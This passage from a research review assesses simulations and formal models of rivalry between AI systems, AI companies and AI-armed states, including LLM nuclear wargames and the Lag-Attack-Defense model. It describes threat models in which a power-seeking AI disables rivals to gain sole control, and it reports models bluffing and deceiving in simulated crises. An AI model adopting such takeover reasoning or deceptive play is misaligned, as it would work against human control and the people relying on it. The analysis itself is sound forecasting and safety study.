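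A simulation of future events avoids this problem because no history of them exists yet. But the models were trained on decades of strategy, fiction and speculation about AI, and may follow that writing instead.

### A nuclear crisis and a race between companies

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model met each rival six times and a copy of itself once. In every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side announced an intention publicly and then chose an action privately, so Payne could measure how often the two differed. Occasionally an accident replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered it knew it was an accident.

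The models bluffed, reasoned about what their opponents believed, and adjusted their reputations. Threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply. No model chose to give in or withdraw, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

Payne regards the deception as spontaneous, but the format makes it an obvious option. On every turn, each model must give a public signal and choose a separate private action, and it must explain any action that differs from its own forecast. If models only had to choose actions, they would have less room to bluff, and readers would see less of the bluffing.

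Results differed sharply between games with and without deadlines. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the two players were equally good, a complete reversal like this would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Across its games against both rivals, Claude won every open-ended game and a third of those with deadlines. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and three-quarters of the others. The scenarios also differed in other ways, such as whether the dispute concerned allies, resources or a regime's survival, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.

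Every game had one winner, but this gives little support to forecasts of hegemony. Eighteen of the 21 games ended in a knockout, and in the other three the rules awarded victory to whichever side was ahead at the end. The games also had only two players, so players could not form coalitions against a rival.

Another simulation from 2026, an open-source prototype, models rival AI developers more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, each played by one of its own models, compete for computing power, money and influence. The simulation also includes the United States and China, whose policies change in response to events and the companies' lobbying. Each turn covers a year, and panels of three language models check the players' moves and judge the results.

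The builders ran the game dozens of times, for three simulated years each time, and no company achieved a "dominant win", a final score at least twice the runner-up's. They caution that three turns are too few to support claims about the long run, and they suggest runs of 10 to 50 turns. If two companies started with equal scores and one company's score grew 10% faster every year, it would be 1.33 times its rival's after three years and would take more than seven years to reach twice its rival's. The players also have no move that eliminates a competitor. The set-up would therefore produce a result close to this one anyway.

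The builders found that the weights in the scoring formula strongly influenced the results. More weight on resources favoured companies that accumulated computing power, and more weight on the judges' view of the companies' conduct favoured restraint. The modeller's choice of attack threshold in Cederman's model also influences the results, but the scoring weights set the players' goals as well.

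### One word, and the instructions that came with it

The builders of the company race let their players exchange messages, citing an experiment in which communication raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) reports this result for a game called the Stag Hunt, played by the language models Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek.

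Each of four players chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four choose the stag, each gets 10 points. If anyone chooses a hare, the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3 each. Hunting the stag earns more points on average than hunting a hare only if the chance that all three others will choose the stag is above 30%. If the others decide independently, a player needs to be about 67% confident that each of them will choose it. Without communication, the models never cooperated. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, they cooperated 96.7% of the time.

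In this game, nobody gains by betraying a cooperating group, because a hare is worth only 3 points and a share of the stag is worth 10. Players therefore need reassurance that the others will cooperate more than they need restraints on betrayal, and a single word can provide that reassurance. A race between AI developers may be different if a company gains by promising to slow down and then secretly continuing.

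The two versions also gave players different instructions. In the version with communication, the prompt told each player that its message was meant to help it coordinate with the others. The version without communication left this out and told players that the game would last ten rounds, although the paper gives the length as three. The jump from 0% to 96.7% therefore measures the combined effect of the channel and the advice on how to use it, which the experiment does not separate.

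Cooperation also depended on which models played together. Madmoun and Lahlou tested two pairs of models, each pair from a single family. The models cooperated 52.2% of the time without communication and always with it. This matters for forecasts about AI because copies of one system, or systems from one company, might coordinate more easily than rivals built separately.

Madmoun and Lahlou then tested communication in a game where a player can gain by letting others contribute. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round and put any number of them into a shared pot. The experimenters multiply the pot and divide it equally, and players can then pay to punish one another. The results depended on the multiplier.

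| Multiplier | Communication | Share of tokens contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 128 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 458 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480 |

When contributions are multiplied by 1.6, each token a player contributes returns only 0.4 to that player, so players are tempted to contribute nothing. Communication raised contributions but left the players worse off, because those who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Players who never contributed or punished would each have kept 200 tokens over the game's ten rounds, more than the average with communication. When the multiplier is 4.0, a player gets back the full token, so the player loses nothing by contributing, and communication helps.

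Prompts act as parameters that are easy to overlook and, like rules of war, hard to sample. For example, Madmoun and Lahlou trained players on simpler games first and gave them written lessons between games. In the same sequence of games, players earned an average of 154 tokens when the lessons came from a language model that analysed the earlier games, and 251 when they got neutral advice, such as to consider their options carefully.

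Sometimes the prompt comes close to specifying the result. In one bidding game in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the instructions tell players to establish cooperation at low bids and to match an opponent who bids low. The players lower their bids and reach the best joint result. This shows that they can carry out such a strategy, but not that they would choose it without those instructions. The speed of messages is also a design choice. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) treats delay as a neglected influence on cooperation and tests it in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

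### Better evidence about AIs than about states?

Language models are poor stand-ins for governments. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario. Payne thinks AI simulations can be powerful tools for strategists, but only after researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

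There is a good argument that language models are better evidence than any fixed rule for forecasts about AIs. Cederman had to invent the threshold at which his states attack, but researchers can observe how willing a real AI system is to attack. Companies could give such systems, or their successors, real authority. Some tendencies may also last from one version to the next. In an earlier tournament of almost 32,000 decisions in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found that Google's model was ruthless, OpenAI's was cooperative even when this badly hurt its results, and Anthropic's was flexible. Payne sees striking parallels with how the newer models behaved in his nuclear games.

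However, the language models in these games are playing roles. They act as a president or a company because a prompt tells them to, and their training text includes a great deal about how presidents behave. Madmoun and Lahlou note that it is hard to tell genuine reasoning from role-play or patterns copied from that text. They also cite research by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari showing that a model's strategy can change dramatically with the story around a game, even when the payoffs stay the same. The prompts also set the players' goals, but one of the main things a forecaster needs to know is what goals advanced AIs would have. In the Stag Hunt, each player's sole objective was to maximize its own score.

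Models can also change a lot from one generation to the next. Hua and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 could not reliably work out that an enemy's enemy might be an ally, while GPT-4 usually could. So a simulation with GPT-3.5 would have misled us about alliances among its successors.

A useful check would be to keep the payoffs fixed and change the story, so that the same model plays a state, a company and an unnamed player. Choices that stayed the same in all three versions would be better evidence about the model itself. Even then, the designer's rules could still determine how many powers remain, because the model supplies only the decisions.

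## Small formal models of AI rivals, and what carries over from states

Besides simulations and games, a few researchers have built small formal models of AI rivalry, each with a handful of quantities and a condition that determines who survives.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein proposed one of the simplest models of AI rivals in a 2023 draft, *The Polarity Problem*. They ask how likely a single AI is to end up shaping the future if at least one AI plans strategically and seeks power. The first such AI has a reason to disable its rivals before they can interfere with its plans, and any later AI has a reason to prepare a defence. The outcome depends on whether the first AI is ready to attack before its rivals are ready to defend themselves.

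### Four lengths of time

Their Lag-Attack-Defense model has four parameters, all measured in time.

- **Takeoff time (TT)** runs from an AI's creation until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
- **Lag time (LT)** is how long after the first AI the second one begins its takeoff.
- **Attack time (AT)** is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
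- **Defence time (DT)** is how long it needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

An attack means any action that permanently disempowers a rival with no defence in place. Counting from the start of the first AI's takeoff, the leader can strike after TT + AT, and its rival's defence is ready after LT + TT + DT. The leader wins outright if it strikes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT, or more simply AT < LT + DT.

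Takeoff time cancels out because both AIs go through it. Suppose the rival lags the leader by 50 days, an attack takes 90 days and a defence takes 10. If takeoff lasts 200 days, the leader strikes on day 290 and the rival has its defence ready on day 260. If takeoff lasts 20 days, the leader strikes on day 110 and the rival is ready on day 80. The rival has 30 days to spare in both cases.

This works only if both takeoffs last equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention that an AI built to share human values might take off more slowly because of the extra constraints on it. If the second AI's takeoff lasted 40 days longer than the first's, its defence would be ready on day 300, ten days too late.

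Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the shape of a takeoff matters too. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI mostly improves itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. The shape of the takeoff makes no difference in the Lag-Attack-Defense model, because an attack succeeds exactly when the rival is undefended, however capable the attacker is.

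That is one of eight assumptions that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein list.

| Assumption | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| The leader can only attack or pursue other goals, and the laggard can only defend or pursue other goals | A desperate laggard that strikes first |
| Both act as soon as they can | A leader that prefers to leave its rival alone |
| Both know who is ahead | Secret projects and bluffs |
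| There are only two AIs | Coalitions |
| An attack succeeds if, and only if, the target has no finished defence | Luck and partial success |
| There is one round | Second attempts |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | Reactions to a rival's preparations |
| The AIs fight instead of bargaining | Deals |

The condition also favours the attacker. If attack and defence take equally long, any lag is enough for the leader to win. A quicker defence can only help the second AI, whereas in Cederman's simulation strong defences also kept the hegemon's potential rivals small.

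### Where the 0.92 comes from

Nobody knows the three remaining durations, so the draft offers two ways to turn guesses about them into a probability. The simpler one assigns a probability to each of the six possible rankings of the durations from longest to shortest. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's example, someone expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack.

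| Longest to shortest | Probability | Powers left |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | One |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | One |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | One |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | One |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | One or two |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | One or two |

If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader wins. The probabilities in the first four rows add up to 0.92, so these guesses imply at least a 0.92 probability of a unipolar outcome. In the last two rows, either outcome is possible. For example, with an attack time of 90 days and a lag of 49, the second AI survives if its defence takes 10 days but not if it takes 45.

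Almost all of the 0.92 comes from the first two rows, which together assume a 90% chance that the lag is longer than an attack. Anyone who accepts that assumption has nearly accepted the conclusion. Someone who expects attacks to take months and lags to last weeks would get a low number from the same model. The draft does not present 0.92 as a forecast, and it would be a mistake to quote it as one.

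The other method gives each duration a bell curve. The draft uses means of 15 days for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, with standard deviations of 3, 3 and 1 days, and puts the chance of a unipolar outcome at about 0.3%. Doubling the standard deviations for the lag and the attack raises the chance to about 8%, with the same means. A very low or very high probability from this method therefore partly reflects how sure the user was about the inputs.

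Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give reasons for the inputs to their model. They think AIs would probably fight largely through cyberattacks, where attackers seem to have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a system has 100 security flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender has only a 1% chance of repairing the flaw the attacker found. But if the defender can find and repair 99 of the 100, an attacker who finds one flaw at random has only a 1% chance of getting in. The advantage may therefore shift to the defender as both sides invest more, and advanced AIs could invest a great deal in finding flaws.

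### When the AIs can choose

In later versions of the model, each AI decides whether to attack by weighing the possible results. The leader attacks if

p × W + (1 − p) × F > N,

where p is its estimate of the chance of winning, and W, F and N are the values it places on winning, on failing and on not attacking.

Suppose a leading AI values winning an attack on its rival at 100 and failing at 0. If it values leaving the rival alone at 50, it attacks only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 50%. If it values leaving the rival alone at 10, it attacks if it thinks its chance is above 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect most power-seeking AIs to value winning far more than leaving a rival alone, so they expect leaders to attack unless failure would be very bad for them. They suggest designing AIs that care much less about the distant future, because such AIs would gain little from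 sole control.

Doubt about who is ahead makes an attack less attractive. With a lag of 120 days, an attack time of 90 days and a defence time of 10 days, the leader's attack succeeds, but the laggard's would fail because it starts too late. An AI that thinks it is equally likely to be the leader or the laggard therefore expects at best an even chance that its attack will succeed, and it also has to worry about being attacked.

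More rivals have a similar effect, since sole control requires defeating all of them. If an AI had a 90% chance against each of five rivals and the results were independent, it would defeat them all only 59% of the time. It would also have to divide its effort among them, which lengthens each attack. But rivals that run on similar software may share flaws, so one successful attack could defeat them all.

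The bargaining assumption is harder to defend. War is costly, so two sides that agree about who would win can usually both do better by striking a deal that reflects the likely outcome. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer with two exceptions described by the political scientist James Fearon, both of which they think would apply here. Bargaining can fail if the sides have private information and reasons to lie about it, or if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. A laggard that made concessions, for example, would still face a leader that could attack later, perhaps with better odds.

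In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein later made a similar argument about conflict between AIs and people. He thinks information failures are especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. The difficulty of measuring capabilities could also apply between AIs, but two AIs might be much better at interpreting each other than people are at interpreting them.

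A reader who commented on the draft thought AIs might be able to make agreements that they cannot break. Several AIs bound by such an agreement would jointly pursue a compromise between their goals, so people would in effect face a single power, formed without a war. Whether bargaining favours a world of several powers therefore depends on whether AIs can permanently merge their aims or only trade with each other.

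The same reader thought the choice between "attack" and "defend" was too crude. They expected more realistic models to favour the leader, because it could use its extra information and resources in many other ways, such as buying up computing power or persuading governments to restrict its rivals.

The most important difference between the Lag-Attack-Defense model and simulations of states is that the model has a single round, while the simulations run for hundreds or thousands. If the first attack fails or never comes, the model ends with two powers remaining. But if each new generation of AI gave some leader an independent 10% chance of a successful attack, a world with several powers would have about a 35% chance of lasting ten generations.

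### Seven weeks or four months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now publishes figures that can serve as a rough measure of the lag. Its Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests of language models into a single scale. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median leading model stayed at the top for about seven weeks.

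Other gaps are longer. Edwards and Emberson (2026) report in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

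Nobody has measured how long an AI would need to attack or defend, so the 90 and 10 days in this table are invented.

| Measured gap | Lag | Lag plus a 10-day defence | Powers left if an attack takes 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of the index | 49 days | 59 days | Two |
| Open models behind closed ones | about 120 days | 130 days | One |
| Chinese models behind American ones | about 210 days | 220 days | One |

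The border lies at a lag of 80 days, the attack time minus the defence time. If AIs worked ten times faster, an attack would take 9 days and a defence 1, so the border would fall to 8 days. A given lag would then be more dangerous, and all three gaps would leave a single power.

One of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's proposals, limiting the resources available to AIs, relies on the reverse effect. In their example, an attack takes 100 days, a defence takes 50 and the rival is 51 days behind, so the leader wins by one day. If scarcer resources make both take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the rival's defence is ready after 126. The proposal works only if attacks take longer than defences, because otherwise the leader wins at any speed.

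The first column of the table is an unreliable measure of a company's lead over its rivals, because it shows time at the top. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.9 on the index in March 2026, and its GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 seven weeks later. A company that overtakes its own model hasn't lost its lead, so rival companies may lag by more than seven weeks. They may also lag by less if they have an unreleased model that is just as good.

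The scores are also imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a range of 158 to 170 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 almost the same range. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so a 12-point range corresponds to about ten months of progress. Some of the error may be common to all models, in which case the gap between two models is known more precisely than either score. Even so, with ranges this wide, the index can't reliably distinguish a lag of seven weeks from no lag.

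Converting points into time causes more trouble. Edwards and Emberson put the average gap between open and closed models at both 8 points and four months, but at 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months. They also compare it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. All these figures are above 80 days, so the choice among them doesn't change the table's answer for open models, though it might with a different attack time.

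The index also measures the wrong ability. Epoch AI calls an index value, on its own, "an abstract number". Two AI systems with equal scores could differ greatly in how well they find security flaws or run a long operation without help. In the formal model, the lag is the time between the takeoffs of two AIs that pursue their own goals. Today's gaps between companies would predict that lag only if the companies stayed roughly the same distance apart until takeoff.

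### Whether a lead grows

One AI's advantage over another can grow even if its lead stays the same in months. Suppose two AIs follow the same path four months apart and capability doubles every six months. The leader is then always about 1.6 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks while the lead stays at four months, the ratio rises.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) assumes that once AI does most of the important work in AI research, one factor drives every strategic capability: how good an actor's best AI is at that research. The best AI then produces the fastest improvements, so the leader moves further ahead. In the paper's forecast, superpowers race for an overwhelming advantage, and the race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates permanently, a trailing superpower attacks before the leader secures that advantage, or people lose control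 of the AIs.

None of these endings is a stable balance between several powers, but the premises largely rule one out. The forecast assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous development, and it applies only if such AI is possible. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes the outcome as harder to predict if progress levels off, because a single factor would no longer decide it.

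Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models the growth of a lead with equations. His two actors are blocs of countries that trade technological progress and investment for income, and they never fight. In the simplest case, with plentiful computer hardware and fast investment, two gaps between the blocs matter once the leader's temporary head start has gone:

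dx/dt = a·x + b·z
dz/dt = c·x + d·z

Here x is the gap in the quality of AI technology, and z is the gap in how widely the economy uses AI, both measured in logarithms. If a is negative, the technology gap tends to close because the follower copies the leader. If a is positive, better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap. b measures how much the leader learns from wider use, c measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and d has the same role for z as a has for x.

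Both gaps close if a + d is negative and a × d is larger than b × c. Sytsma notes that if a is −0.14, the technology gap halves about every five years, other things being equal. With d also at −0.14, a × d is about 0.02. If b and c are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gaps close. If b and c are both 0.2, their product is 0.04. Each gap would still close on its own, but their effects on each other make both grow, eventually doubling about every 12 years.

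So a lead can last without AI that rapidly improves itself, but only if b and c are large enough, and nobody has measured them for advanced AI. Sytsma therefore ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges. Some ended in convergence and others in runaway divergence, and he calls decisive advantage "a robust structural possibility but not an inevitability". He also found that a follower gains far more by responding early than by making a greater effort later.

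A shortage of chips, data centres or electricity can slow the process by limiting where the leader can use its better AI. The leader's higher income lets it build more capacity, though, and in some simulations this removes the limit. The model leaves out war, loss of control over AI and any third bloc that might join the follower. Sytsma treats a hundredfold gap in income as a severe case, but the follower still exists even then, so the leader can become the only first-rank power without absorbing any rival.

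Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects several AI powers to last. His reasons are that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, that hardware can only grow so fast, and that the gaps between competitors are narrow. In Sytsma's terms, diminishing returns would keep *a* low, and slow hardware growth would limit how quickly *z* can widen. Epoch's figures support the claim of narrow gaps for companies, but less so for countries.

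*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the premise that superpowers will race. It argues that halting work on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, depending on factors such as the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain the outcome is.

In an invented example, two states each value an agreed halt at 50, sole victory at 100 and losing control of AI at 0. A state that secretly breaks the agreement wins unless it loses control, so cheating has the higher expected value only if the chance of losing control is below 50%. If victory is worth 70, that threshold falls to about 29%. Leaders who think the danger is small would still race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that the room for a halt currently looks limited, though it reports signs of change.

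### What carries over from states

Simulations of states assume features that modellers seldom have to defend, because real states more or less have them. AI rivals might be AI systems acting for themselves, companies that own AI systems, or states armed with AI, and each feature has to be checked separately for each of these three kinds of rival.

| Feature of the state models | AI systems | AI companies | States armed with AI |
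|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | No. They run on computers, possibly in many places | Partly. They own or rent data centres inside states | Yes |
| Only neighbours fight | No | No | Partly. Invasions need access, but missiles and cyberattacks do not |
| Slow growth | Doubtful. Software copies quickly, hardware grows slowly | Partly | Mostly, unless AI greatly speeds up the economy |
| Fixed identity | No. They can copy, merge or change | Partly. They merge, split and lose staff | Mostly |
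| Resources gained by conquest | Partly. Theft copies software without removing it | Rarely. They buy rivals | Partly. Land yes, advanced industry much less |

**AI systems** fit worst. The five-state ring used earlier can show how much two of these features matter. If each state compares itself with the poorest state anywhere, instead of the poorer of its two neighbours, and everything else stays the same, the share of runs that end in hegemony rises from 22% to 44%, and the share that end with three powers falls from 44% to 22%. Axelrod's sea-power variant shifted outcomes in the same direction.

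Changing what the winner gains has the opposite effect. If a winner on the original ring still eliminates the loser but gains none of its wealth, the game always ends with A, C and E left, whatever the order of moves. An AI that disabled a rival by destroying its software might be in roughly this position, unless it also took over the rival's computers. An AI that stole a copy of a rival's software would gain all of it while the rival lost nothing, which would help laggards catch up without eliminating anyone.

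AI systems may therefore lack neighbours and gain little from conquest. On the ring, the first makes hegemony more likely and the second makes it less likely. We can't tell from the ring which effect would be stronger, because nobody knows how much an AI would gain from conquest.

A more basic problem is deciding what counts as one power, since polarity is the number of powers. A thousand copies of one AI might act as a single power, or they might diverge and become rivals. A developer can also retrain an AI to pursue different aims under the same name. In the simulations by Johnson and colleagues, a state that loses its capital breaks up. An AI with copies in many data centres has no equivalent of a capital, though the people who own the machines may be able to switch it off.

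**AI companies** look more like states, since they have budgets, leaders and rivals they can name. But unlike the simulated states, companies have an authority above them. A company that sabotaged a competitor's data centre would expect police and lawsuits. It can normally absorb a competitor only if the owners agree to sell, and regulators may block the sale. The buyer also can't be sure of keeping what it bought, because researchers, unlike simulated provinces, can resign and take their knowledge elsewhere.

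Companies also depend on the same suppliers, so one can outbid another for chips without a fight. These are reasons to study their rivalry with the economics of competition before turning to models of war. Epoch's seven-week figure also applies to rivalry between companies, since it describes products they release. If governments took over the leading laboratories, as the heavily state-sponsored race in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* implies, the rivalry would become one between states.

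**States armed with AI** fit most of the simulations' assumptions, including territory, lasting identities and no world government above them, so evidence from simulated states applies best to them. The seven-month gap between Chinese and American AI models is a better proxy for how far one such state trails another than the seven-week gap between leading products.

One important difference is that an advanced industry is harder to conquer than farmland, since a captured chip factory may be useless without foreign machines, materials and engineers. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea are critical to the supply chain, though it predicts that superpowers will develop their own supply chains within a few years.

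Nuclear weapons matter more, and the simulated worlds of Cederman, Axelrod and Kuperman have none. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a state can gain a decisive advantage only if it brings the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting demanding technical conditions. For example, an attack that destroyed 99% of a rival's 1,000 warheads would leave ten. The Lag-Attack-Defense model cannot represent this result, because its attacks either succeed or fail. But *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that foreign governments may be extremely worried about a decisive advantage even while it is uncertain whether one is technically possible, and a frightened government might attack early.

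The number of powers also differs, since only two countries are close to the lead in AI. With two leading powers, balancing depends on weaker countries siding with the follower. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes another choice, the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes it wins. The wager succeeds only if that superpower gets the decisive AI first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. If each of these had a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones had happened, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even then, the superpower could do as it liked with its ally.

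## What became of simulation in international relations

Scholars of international relations have simulated states for more than sixty years, long enough to judge how useful the method is. If they gave it up because it didn't work, anyone applying it to rival AIs has reason to be wary. If they lost interest because other methods came into fashion, or never lost interest, its history is much weaker evidence about whether it would work for AIs.

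### From Guetzkow's players to artificial worlds

Harold Guetzkow, a political scientist at Northwestern University, developed the Inter-Nation Simulation in the late 1950s. Players governed invented countries, and formulas calculated how their decisions affected each country's economy, its army and its government's chances of staying in office. People made the decisions, as in Van Belle's later internet game. Guetzkow and his colleagues published a book about such simulations for researchers and teachers in 1963.

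Other programs had no players. Stuart Bremer, who with Michael Mihalka had simulated states fighting on a board of hexagons, later developed GLOBUS, a computer model of political and economic change around the world. His book about it came out in 1987. Unlike the hexagon world, GLOBUS represented real countries.

Pepinsky mentions an early case in which simulation clearly succeeded. In 1966 Klahr used a computer to study the paradox of voting, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A, so no option wins. With three voters, three options and every ranking equally likely, anyone can work out by hand that this happens in one case out of 18. Nobody had a formula for every number of voters and options, so Klahr simulated votes to get approximate answers. He could do this because, unlike a modeller of world politics, he knew all the rules. Voters compare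 two options at a time, and the one with more votes wins.

In the 1990s the study of complex systems brought simulation a new audience. Economists borrowed the sandpile idea from physicists, and Cederman took it into international relations. In 1996 Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published *Growing Artificial Societies*, in which a few simple rules produced recognizable markets. According to Pepinsky, a 1999 review suggested that simulation might become a fourth method for social scientists, alongside verbal argument, data analysis and mathematical modelling. Pepinsky advised them to hesitate before treating it as one.

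### Was there a decline?

In 2005 Pepinsky wrote that simulations had produced provocative results, but that their contributions to the literature "remain rather marginal". In the same article he called the field "vibrant". In a 2014 review of agent-based models, Scott de Marchi and Scott Page described the models' uptake in political science as "steady and growing".

These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Pepinsky was judging what scholars had learned from simulations, while de Marchi and Page were describing how many scholars used them, and use can grow without scholars learning much. Simulation could also have grown elsewhere in political science while it shrank in international relations, since modellers of elections and legislatures were busy with party competition around 2011.

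The closest thing to a count of simulation studies is *International Relations in the US Academy* (Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues, 2011), which classified 2,806 articles from 12 leading journals by method. These were about half of the articles those journals published on international relations between 1980 and 2007. Overall, 13% used formal models, such as game theory. In security journals, the share peaked at 21% in 1987 and fell to 7% around 2000. By 2006, 53% of all articles used statistics to test hypotheses.

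None of these figures is a count of simulations. *Journal Article Database Codebook* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) has categories for statistics, case studies, formal models, counterfactuals, experiments, conceptual analysis, description and policy analysis, but none for simulation. It requires a formal model to contain derived equations or diagrams such as game trees, so a simulation whose rules exist only as a program might not qualify. Some simulations might even count as statistics, such as Cederman's study of war sizes, which fitted a line to a set of numbers. So simulation could have declined along with formal modelling, or it could have grown.

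The sample may also be too small to settle the matter. If simulations made up 1% of the articles in the first half of the period and 0.5% in the second, the coders would have found about 14 and then about 7. Even if the true rate had never changed, chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 9% of the time. The database has since grown to 9,118 articles, up to 2018. At the same rates, its two halves would contain about 46 and 23 simulations, and chance would produce such a fall less than 1% of the time. Searching these articles for simulations could therefore answer the question, though the search would also turn up many statistical articles that use simulated data to check their estimates.

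A count of 12 journals would still miss a good deal of work published elsewhere. Turchin's model of ancient empires appeared in a general science journal, Cederman's invented world in a book, and Bremer and Mihalka's in a chapter. Sharman and Weaver, in *Between the Covers*, classified 500 books on international relations and found them much less quantitative than articles in the leading journals. According to a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, 58% of books use qualitative methods and 9.3% use quantitative ones. The post mentions only "the rare formal model".

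Many researchers outside international relations use agent-based modeling. Domenteanu, Cibu and colleagues (*The World of Agent-Based Modeling*, 2025) collected 11,477 papers on it from all fields between 1996 and 2024, or nearly 400 a year.

No count shows whether simulation declined in international relations. Models of whole state systems kept appearing after 2010, including those by Johnson and colleagues (2011), Turchin's team (2013) and Bennett (2022). But most were published outside the discipline's leading journals, and there are too few to show a trend.

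### Why it may have lost ground

Even people who build these models complain that they are hard to test. In *Evidence-Driven Computational Modeling*, a guide for political scientists, Bhavnani, Donnay and Reul write that modellers tend to include too many factors because adding one is easy. As a rule of thumb, they consider a model too complicated once nobody can fully explore the effect of each parameter.

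Statistics offered scholars better career prospects than simulation did. Maliniak and colleagues found that the share of articles using statistics rose every year from 1992 to 2006, apart from small dips in 1996 and 2001. From 1996, statistical articles also received more citations than qualitative ones. But statistics was also rising during the complexity wave, when Cederman still found readers for his simulated states. Game theory lost ground in the security journals as well, although its results don't depend on code that can be lost or on lucky runs. This suggests that simulation declined partly because abstract theory in general was under pressure.

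Researchers also rarely built on one another's programs. Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer had to work from a paper copy of Cederman's code, and Madge and colleagues needed Turchin's help to rebuild his model. Land-use researchers have the same problem, which David O'Sullivan and colleagues named the YAAWN syndrome, for "Yet Another Agent-based model, Whatever, Nevermind". Modellers already have part of the remedy, a standard format for describing their models called ODD. Alvarez, Brida and London report in *Agent Based Models and Simulation in Social Sciences* that it has become the main format, and Grimm and his colleagues used it in their replications.

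### Modellers who moved to data

Better data gave scholars another reason to stop using invented worlds. Researchers can now map violent events by date and location, and some modellers have replaced abstract grids with maps of real cities. Nils Weidmann, who had worked with Cederman on the simulation of overconfident states, built a model of violence in Baghdad with Idean Salehyan. Bhavnani and colleagues built one of Jerusalem.

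Bhavnani's team later modelled hunger in Karamoja, a region of Uganda, by simulating households that face drought and conflict. If a household's nutrition is stable and sufficient, it carries on as before. If its situation changes sharply, it tries something at random, copies a neighbour or combines existing strategies. The team bases the model on household surveys and plans to check it on cases it was not built from, which is possible because hunger affects many regions and returns year after year. Nobody can test a model of the world's great powers in this way, because there is only one such system at a time.

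Cederman made a similar move. He, Andreas Wimmer and others compiled data on which ethnic groups in each country have had a share of government power since 1946, and found that excluded groups were more likely to rebel. In a 2017 *Science* article on the limits of conflict prediction, he and Weidmann described substantial progress but warned against expecting too much.

ViEWS, a forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, is an example of how such predictions can be scored. Every month the researchers publish forecasts of armed conflict up to three years ahead, made with statistical models and machine learning. They can then compare the forecasts with records of who fought and how many people died. Forecasts of this kind can be measured with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for war and 0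 for peace, so lower scores are better.

Suppose ten of 100 countries are at war. A month later, eight of the ten are still at war, two are at peace, and two other countries have gone to war. A forecaster who gave every country a 10% chance of war gets a Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Another, using only a list of the wars under way at the start, gave 80% to the ten countries already at war and 2% to the rest, and gets 0.036. More than half of her error comes from the two new wars, which she had no way to predict.

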